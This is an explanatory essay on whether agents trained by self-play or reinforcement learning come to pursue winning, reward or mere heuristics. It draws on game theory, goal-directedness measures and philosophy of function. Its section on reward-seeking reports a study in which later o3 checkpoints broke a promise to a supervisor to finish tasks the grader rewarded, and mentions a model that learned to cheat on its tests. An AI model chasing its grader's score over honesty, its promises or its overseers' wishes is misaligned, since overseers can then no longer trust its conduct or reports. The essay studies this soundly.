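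Dekel and colleagues also found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. The firms' outcome can be stable without being efficient (both would be better off with $t = 0$) because they can differ only in $t$, whereas Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences. Suppose a new kind of firm wants only to match its rival's output. Against an ordinary firm with $t = 0.2$, it produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, just as an ordinary firm would. But two matching firms can settle on 0.25 each and earn 0.125, so matching firms can spread even though, like the ordinary firms, they don't want only profit.

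### When rivals can't see what an agent wants

Now suppose nobody can observe $t$. In a population where every firm has $t = 0.2$, each produces 0.4. A newcomer that wants only profit produces 0.3 and earns 0.09, more than the 0.08 the others earn. Its rival doesn't know it is facing an unusual firm, so it keeps producing 0.4. If the rival could see the newcomer's preferences, it would raise its output to 0.467, and the newcomer would earn only 0.071.

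Selection therefore lowers $t$ until each firm produces one third, the same amount as firms that want only profit. Dekel and colleagues proved more generally that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs.

That result constrains what agents do, but not why they do it. A firm with a fixed habit of producing one third earns the same as a firm that calculates the most profitable output. So even when selection makes an agent behave as if it wants the score, the agent may only have a good heuristic.

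Partial visibility falls in between. Suppose two firms learn each other's weights in a share $p$ of their meetings, and otherwise each assumes that the other is typical. The stable weight is then

$$t = \frac{2p}{9 + p}$$

This is 0.2 when firms always see each other's preferences, about 0.11 when they see them half the time, and 0.02 when they see them a tenth of the time. Heifetz and colleagues likewise show that payoff-maximising behaviour need not win out when preferences are imperfectly observed. Dekel and colleagues found that their results for outcomes without random mixing mostly hold under small changes in visibility, except that even a tiny chance of preferences being seen can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium.

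### Why chess is different

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess or Go, visible preferences bring no such advantage. If the game favours neither side, perfect play guarantees an average result of at least 0. Suppose player A wants only to win and player B wants something else. If A knows what B will do and plays a best response, A gets at least 0, so B gets at most 0. Two players like A get 0 against each other, so B can't do better against A than another A would.

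The firm gained because its rival's most profitable reaction also helped the firm. In a zero-sum game, a reaction that helps the rival hurts the agent by the same amount. Zero-sum games can be exceptions without contradicting the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues, which covers only "almost every game".

The argument shows that agents like B can't displace agents like A, but not that agents like A will take over. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die also averages 0 against everyone. The argument also assumes that both players act perfectly on what they want, which no trained agent does in a game as hard as Go. It doesn't cover games with more than two sides. In Diplomacy, for example, a player known to want revenge may escape attacks that a player who only wanted to win would suffer.

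### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents come close to the economists' set-up, because each agent learned to maximise its own internal reward while match results determined which internal rewards spread. An agent's internal reward could come from picking up a flag, returning it or tagging an opponent, as well as from captures.

Agents that learned from match results alone or from a fixed points scheme did much worse than the full agents. Part of the difference came from other features of the full agents, including a network working on two timescales. Still, the runs are evidence that an agent that learns to pursue something other than victory can win more often than one trained only on victory.

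Agents gained because internal rewards for flag events made learning easier. Unlike the firms, they didn't gain by influencing their opponents, who couldn't see those rewards. Suppose that picking up the flag raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. An agent would need roughly 1,600 matches with the pick-up and 1,600 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference from wins alone. An internal reward for the pick-up gives the agent a signal the first time it picks up the flag.

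The economic models leave out learning, because they assume players already know how to get what they want. An agent that still has to learn benefits from wants that quickly lead it to good behaviour. Selection on wins is therefore less likely to produce agents that want only to win.

The last few seconds of a match would help to show what these agents learned to pursue. If an agent's team leads by one capture with no time left to carry another flag home, picking one up may no longer help it win, so an agent playing to win should protect the lead. An agent that had learned to value the pick-up itself might still go for the flag, but so might one that grabbed any nearby flag out of habit.

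### How a trait spreads through training

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. The answers compete, but the model writes each one independently, so no answer can influence another, and the advantage that visible preferences gave the firms doesn't arise.

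Researchers have borrowed the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe what happens to a trait in this process. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with the score:

$$\Delta \bar z \propto \text{Cov}(z, r)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the answer's reward. If a share $p$ of answers has the trait and their average reward is $g$ higher than that of the rest, the covariance is $p(1 - p)g$. With $g = 0.1$, it is 0.025 when half the answers have the trait and about 0.0001 when one in a thousand does. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it is useful.

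Selection can spread a trait that doesn't itself earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, it couldn't spread.

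If agents that want the score become more common during training, the cause may be some other ability they also have, rather than their wanting the score.

Equations of this kind can make useful predictions about real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one with a single constant, taken from one training run. Across 318 runs, the predicted improvement in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual improvement. A related equation, using measurements made before reinforcement learning, correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

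### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A language model's grader is the program that scores its answers in training. A model that has learned to do what users want behaves the same as one that has learned to do what the grader rewards whenever the same answer would satisfy users and earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes a model that has only learned actions that happen to earn reward.

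Their method works as follows:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that rewards one behaviour and another authority that prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks in code while the company's leadership wants single ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
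3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. Measure how far behaviour moves towards whatever each copy believes the grader rewards.

The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. The second authority is needed because a model may guess one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want it to obey the law.

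To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its preference less thoroughly than the other two.

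They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other authority. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and the leadership, the model's choice between them changed much less during training.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. In each case, the documents described the leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

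| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it did before reading any documents. That rate changed a lot when it read documents about a grader that rewards honesty. We would expect this if the model had been breaking promises because it thought doing so would score well.

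The evidence has limits. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and partly uncertain. The documents about the grader may also have been more persuasive in some way the researchers didn't notice. The test can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals.

In other models, reinforcement learning can increase sensitivity to the grader, but it doesn't always do so. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests followed the grader's preferred coding style more than the unmodified version did, with an average gap of 86 percentage points instead of 33. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement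 learning, and didn't find the effect.

Even a strong result wouldn't show that reward is the only thing selection could teach an agent to want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. In population-based training, for instance, an agent might want to win, to have a high rating, or to have the algorithm copy it. If the algorithm always copies the agents with the most wins, all three lead to the same behaviour.

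### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, offers the hypothesis that training on more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An environment here is one kind of task with its own way of scoring answers.

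Suppose there is enough computation to train an agent for 10,000 steps. Divided evenly among ten environments, that is 1,000 steps in each, which may be plenty for learning habits that work only there. Divided among 1,000 environments, it is ten steps in each. In either case, the agent can practise a strategy that works everywhere on all 10,000 steps.

The post's mathematical model shows what this argument needs. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on habits suited to that task. If $p$ is the share that reasons about reward, the average reward is

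$$pR + (1 - p)H$$

where $R$ is the average for attempts that reason about reward and $H$ is the average for the rest. The main result rests on these assumptions:

- Reasoning about reward is rare at first, but earns more than the habits do.
- Either approach could eventually earn a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it.
- When reasoning about reward becomes more common in one environment, it also becomes more common in others. Habits learned in one environment help little elsewhere.
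- Getting better at one approach doesn't improve the other.
- The model trains on all environments at once.

Reasoning about reward therefore has to become common before the habits catch up and remove its advantage. As a rough illustration, suppose it would take 1,000 units of training in a single environment to become common, while the habits catch up after 50. It would lose its advantage long before it became common. If 25 environments all push in the same direction and the effect carries over fully, it takes only 40 units, so it becomes common before the habits catch up. If it were ten times as rare at first, it would take about ten times as long to spread and so need about ten times as many environments. In the post's simulations, too, training had to be more varied when reward-seeking was rarer at the start.

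The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the one that the two approaches don't help each other. A model that reasons about what the grader rewards still needs to know how to write the program. A commenter points out that arithmetic is useful across many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour general skills instead of an interest in the score. The prediction about reward-seeking depends on whether thinking about the grader is useful in its own right, for example because the grader has flaws that a model can exploit.

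### Do changing opponents count as variety?

Changing opponents can provide the right kind of variety only if habits that work against one opponent fail against another. Cyclic games are therefore more promising than nearly transitive ones, where the same good habits work against almost everyone and agents are under little pressure to learn anything more flexible.

Take matches of ten games of rock-paper-scissors against opponents who each repeat a single move. One agent always plays paper. A second agent plays paper in the first game, sees the opponent's move, and plays whatever beats it in the other nine. These are their average results per game:

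| Opponents in the pool | Always paper | Paper, then counter |
|---|---|---|
| All play rock | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% rock, 10% paper, 10% scissors | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0.90 |

When every opponent in the pool always plays rock, an agent that adapts does no better than one that always plays paper, so selection doesn't favour it. Its advantage grows as the pool becomes more mixed.

For an agent that adapts to keep its advantage, its varied opponents have to be present at the same time or change quickly. Suppose everyone plays rock for a month and then everyone switches to scissors. The agent that adapts does better just after the switch, but the two agents are level again once the other has learned to play rock. Plain self-play resembles this case, since the agent faces only its latest copy. Leagues and archives bring back old opponents alongside new ones, so they give agents that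 adapt a more lasting advantage. The agent also has to tell its opponents apart early enough to use the information.

A pool of shifting opponents favours agents that work out how to beat the current opponent. That is close to wanting to win in general, but it isn't the same as wanting the score. In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns +1 against any opponent, so changing the opponent can't distinguish an agent that wants to win from one that wants the +1. To distinguish them, a designer would have to change what earns reward, for instance by sometimes rewarding losses, and let the agent know which rule applied.

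Language models face something like this in ordinary training, because different tasks reward different things and the training text includes descriptions of how graders work. A chess network that receives only the board position, by contrast, has no information about how its training was scored. It could still learn to recognise winning positions, but it is hard to see how it could represent the reward as something separate from winning.

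## When is it right to say that such an agent has a goal?

An agent trained by self-play may play as if it wants to win. Two philosophical accounts of goals give different answers about whether it really has that goal. On the first, an agent has a goal if assuming it has that goal helps us predict what it will do. On the second, an agent's goal depends on its history, particularly on what its earlier versions did that led training to keep them.

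### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the next move of a chess computer:

- From the *physical stance*, we trace the electrical signals through the machine.
- From the *design stance*, we use our knowledge of the program and assume that each part works as designed.
- From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most rational move for it.

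The best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals in the relevant sense as long as attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour. Whether to treat it this way is a practical decision.

The prediction depends on the computer's information as well as its goal. For example, the most rational move may depend on whether the computer knows that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. If a prediction fails, we usually first revise our view of what the agent knows or how it weighs its goals. We stop assuming that it is rational and go back to the design stance only after many failures.

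Dennett also gives an example that works well as a test. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. The mouse will poke its nose into the air if it has learned only a series of movements, but will take a fifth step if it wants the food.

Changing an agent's opponent tests whether the agent will adjust its behavior to reach the same goal. The predator robot that spun on the spot in front of prey that moved back and forth failed this test, because it repeated a movement that didn't help it catch the prey.

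### KataGo from the intentional stance

Assuming that KataGo wants to win predicts its play well in ordinary games of Go, but not when an attacker threatens a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine used his knowledge of this flaw to beat the program, an approach closer to the design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from how it is designed.

We could rescue the prediction by assuming that KataGo falsely believes rings are safe. That is reasonable if this belief also predicts what KataGo does with rings nobody has tested yet. If we have to add another false belief for every new kind of loss, the goal no longer helps us predict what KataGo will do.

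A goal may describe an agent well in some situations and badly in others. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended this kind of limited description in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), arguing that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories. On this view, it is a mistake to demand that they apply in every possible state of the world.

One objection is that the answer depends on who is predicting. Someone with a copy of KataGo's network and enough computing power could predict its moves without attributing goals to it. Dennett accepts this, since he treats the stances as strategies we can switch between.

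The account ignores how the agent works, which is a more serious objection for anyone who wants to know what self-play produces. Dennett himself points out that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it doesn't confirm any particular picture of its design. On this account, a planner and a huge collection of heuristics that always made the same moves would both have the goal of winning. Saying that an agent pursues winning in general would differ from saying that it has a mix of heuristics only where the two descriptions imply different moves. Evidence of look-ahead inside a network would matter only as a clue to its future behaviour.

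### Goals that come from history

The second account comes from the philosophy of biology. A nose warms the air and also holds up a pair of glasses, but only warming the air is its function, because noses spread by doing that. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the theory of selected-effect functions. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, combine several versions into one definition. Roughly, a trait has the function of producing an effect if:

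1. The trait varied among ancestors.
2. Having the trait made the effect more likely.
3. The effect helped those ancestors reproduce.
4. This advantage influenced how common the trait is now.

Population-based training fits the definition closely, because the algorithm copies the better agents with variations. A single network trained by small adjustments fits less well, because it has no offspring. But Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes a broader theory by Justin Garson, in which keeping some things and dropping others can also create functions.

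Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that having a goal requires a history of learning or selection, and that reinforcement learning provides the right kind. A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what comes next, and it learns to take actions that earn nothing at once but make later rewards possible, such as a sacrifice in chess. In contrast, a network that learns to label photographs is given the correct label for each one, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next.

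"Selection" is only a loose description of how such a network learns. *Models don't get reward* points out that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that would score well. Training is less likely to arrive at a policy if a slightly less competent version of it would do terribly, even if the fully learned policy would earn as much reward as a safer one.

### What was a self-play agent selected for?

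Only games that took place can explain why training kept a policy, and all of those games were against members of the opponent pool. The historical account therefore suggests that the agent's goal is to beat its past opponents.

But each time the agent beat an opponent, it also won, so we can't tell from its history whether its goal was to win or to beat that particular opponent.

Millikan's theory suggests a way to combine them. She calls the conditions in which a trait's ancestors performed its function "Normal". KataGo's function could be to win, and its Normal conditions could include opponents who don't attack large rings. A loss to a ring attack would then be a failure outside Normal conditions, not evidence that KataGo had some other aim.

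A function is a standard for judging behaviour, and it doesn't predict behaviour by itself. A blocked nose still has the function of warming air. In the same way, KataGo could keep the function of winning however many games it lost. To predict how it will play against an unfamiliar opponent, we also need to know whether its methods still work, which we can't tell from its history.

### Functions when rivals keep changing

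Christie and colleagues object that the theory gives poor explanations when rivals evolve too. Suppose zebras' stripes reduce fly bites only because flies specialise in biting plain animals, which are more common. If striped animals become common, flies evolve to prefer them and stripes attract bites. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, with stripes increasing bites about half the time. Under the theory, the function of stripes would still be to reduce bites.

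Okasha (2022) replies in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that the theory works if evolution settles at a stable point where each individual's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. A function is only part of the explanation for a trait, so leaving out the facts about rivals doesn't defeat the theory.

Okasha agrees that cycles are a problem. Among male side-blotched lizards in California, orange-throated males are very aggressive, blue-throated males are less so, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, so each type keeps rising and falling in number. The theory gives all three strategies a function because each was favoured at some time. Okasha thinks this is wrong, because at any moment most of the lizards use a strategy that does badly in the current population. Requiring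 a strategy to be useful now would not help much, because functions would then appear and disappear as the cycle turned.

Self-play in a cyclic game has the same problem. Training may keep an agent that plays paper because paper beat rock, but by the time anyone uses the agent, its opponents may all be playing scissors. The historical account gives a clearer answer when self-play settles on a policy that is a best response to itself.

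### Turning prediction into a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Let $U$ be the value of an outcome under the proposed goal. If an agent chooses once in situation $s$, the measure predicts that it takes action $a$ with probability

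$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

$\beta$ stands for the agent's skill. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Of all policies with the same average result, this one is the most random, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and skill.

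With $n$ available actions, the score of the actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

The maximum uses the skill level that fits best, so an imperfect agent can still get a positive score. For a longer task, the formula adds up the decisions and accounts for their later consequences.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. The score is

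$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac12 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

The score measures how strong the evidence is that the agent isn't acting at random. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If a mouse scored 0.193, its behaviour over 20 choices would typically be about 47 times as likely under the cheese-seeking model as under random movement, since $e^{20 \times 0.193} \approx 47$.

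### The measure applied to rock-paper-scissors

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on an agent crossing a small grid, not on games between two players. The calculations for rock-paper-scissors below are an extension of their work and not results from it. Let $U$ be the payoff of the game, and let the opponent always play rock:

| Policy | Average payoff | MEG for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
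| Always scissors | −1 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent who always plays rock, always playing paper gets the highest possible score because a skilled player who wants to win would certainly do the same. Always playing scissors gets the same score because losing every game is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

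The equal mixture can't be exploited, but it scores zero on average against every opponent. An agent that plays it is choosing uniformly at random, so attributing a goal to the agent can't predict its moves better than guessing does.

That might seem to be a coincidence of this game, where the equilibrium happens to be an equal mixture. Suppose instead that rock's win over scissors pays double. The equilibrium is now to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who does this, the three moves earn

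$$\text{rock: } -\tfrac12 + \tfrac24 = 0, \qquad \text{paper: } \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0, \qquad \text{scissors: } -\tfrac24 + \tfrac12 = 0$$

Every move is equally good against this opponent, so if the agent's goal is to win, we should predict that it plays each move a third of the time, whatever its level of skill. The equilibrium policy plays paper twice as often as either other move, but every policy scores zero here, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

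The reason appears only if the opponent adapts. Suppose the opponent learns the agent's probabilities and plays a best response to them. An equal mixture now loses a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock, while the equilibrium mixture still breaks even, and no other policy does. The goal of getting the best payoff therefore predicts exactly these proportions, and the score becomes

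$$2 \times \tfrac14\log\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac12 + \log 3 \approx 0.06$$

The score is small because each move is hard to guess even when you know the exact probabilities. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors it would stay at zero, because the best policy against an adapting opponent is to play each move with equal probability. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a goal in games where good play involves randomness.

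This last step also changes the definition. In MEG the payoff depends on the agent's action, but an adapting opponent makes it depend on the probabilities of the actions the agent didn't take. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure for assuming that nobody else reacts to the agent. In their example, two mice race for cheese and one sees the other move away from it. The first mouse's best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods that handle such cases look for equilibria, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

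### The score depends on the pool

MEG describes behaviour in the situations an agent actually meets, so it can change when the opponents do. Go back to the ordinary payoffs, and suppose that each opponent always plays one move and the agent can see which kind of opponent it faces:

| Opponents, in equal shares | Always paper | The move that beats each opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.10 | 1.10 |
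| Rock and paper | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 0 | 1.10 |

When the pool contains only rock-players, the two agents seem to pursue winning equally. Adding scissors-players shows that one of them isn't pursuing winning at all, although its behaviour hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this to future work.

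### Some goal fits any policy

In the last row, the agent that always plays paper scores zero for the goal of winning, but it would score the full 1.10 for the goal of playing paper. In general, for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, we can invent a reward given only for those actions, and the policy will look perfectly goal-directed. We can't use such a goal to predict what the agent will do in a new position, because we have to see what it does there before we can define the reward.

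MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting us restrict the goal to outcomes, such as who won, rather than the agent's own actions. One could also penalise complicated goals. Either way, someone has to decide in advance which goals are worth considering.

Several goals may still fit the agent's behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a tennis player who may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In Go, the moves of a player who is far ahead would help distinguish these goals, since only a player who cares about the margin has a reason to keep fighting for extra points.

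An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a measure can give too narrow a goal a higher score than the true one. They enlarged the rewarded area of their grid from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true reward fell, because the area became easier to reach by accident. But its score for the best-fitting reward stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the reward it was really following.

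A self-play agent could mislead us in the same way. If it wins every game with an early attack, "win by attacking early" will fit its play better than "win". To find out whether the attack is part of the goal, we need to test the agent against an opponent that beats early attacks.

### Other measures

MEG counts a skilled player's deliberate mistake and a weak player's honest one in the same way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare an agent with what it could achieve if it made full use of its own abilities:

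$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

If random play earns 10 points, the agent earns 13 and its abilities would allow 15, it scores (13 − 10)/(15 − 10) = 0.6. The researchers estimated these abilities by testing parts of a task separately. Most of the language models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before, could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. For KataGo, a similar test would check whether it can recognise a threatened ring when nothing else is at stake. If it can't, its losses to ring attacks are no evidence that it isn't trying to win.

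Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. A high ratio suggests that the agent is optimising something, but it doesn't identify the goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses two simpler measures, the share of attempts that reach a goal and the share of actions that match perfect play. The second could mislead in odds games, where setting a trap may beat a human opponent even though it departs from perfect play.

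Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They also doubt that goals can be found inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a separate program couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. But these networks only sorted points into groups, which requires no planning. Researchers have found information about later moves in the activations of chess networks, so the failure doesn't generalise to every kind of network or every method of examining them.

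Their first point is harder to answer, but evidence is still relevant to it. Even if people choose which goals to compare, the agent's behavior determines which of those goals predicts its next hundred games.

### Cycles between players are not cycles in preferences

"Intransitive" describes both games like rock-paper-scissors and inconsistent preferences, so the two are easy to confuse. An agent with cyclic preferences might prefer a win to a draw, a draw to a loss, and a loss to a win, so no single ranking of outcomes could describe what it wants.

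A cycle in who beats whom requires nothing of the kind. Suppose a player can choose between only two moves in each of three games:

| Opponent's move | Available moves | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock or paper | Paper | Win instead of a draw |
| Paper | Paper or scissors | Scissors | Win instead of a draw |
| Scissors | Scissors or rock | Rock | Win instead of a draw |

A player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock has the same preference for winning in all three games. The player would seem to have cyclic preferences among the moves only if we ignored what the opponents played. Likewise, if self-play produces an agent that plays rock, then one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, each of them could want to win. To find cyclic preferences, we would have to keep the situation fixed and look at the agent's choices between outcomes.

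### What each reading predicts

The three readings predict almost the same play against a strong, conventional opponent, because it resembles the opponents in training. A much weaker opponent makes mistakes that training opponents rarely made, so the best move may depend on expecting those mistakes. An opponent built to attack the agent leads it into positions where its usual replies fail.

The predictions below are about how the agent plays, not whether it wins, and assume it has enough information to recognise what its opponent is doing.

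| Reading | Strong conventional opponent | Much weaker opponent | Purpose-built attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning in general** | Sound play, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones | Sets traps and keeps the game complicated when it is behind | Abandons its usual replies once it can see that they are losing |
| **Beating the opponents it met** | Sound play, as if against a training partner | Expects replies as good as its training partners', and so misses chances to exploit mistakes | Keeps making the replies that would have beaten its training partners |
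| **A mix of heuristics** | Sound play in familiar positions, with occasional lapses set off by irrelevant details | Usually wins by habit, but plays erratically when bad moves lead to strange positions | Fails when certain patterns appear, even if it can tell that it is losing |
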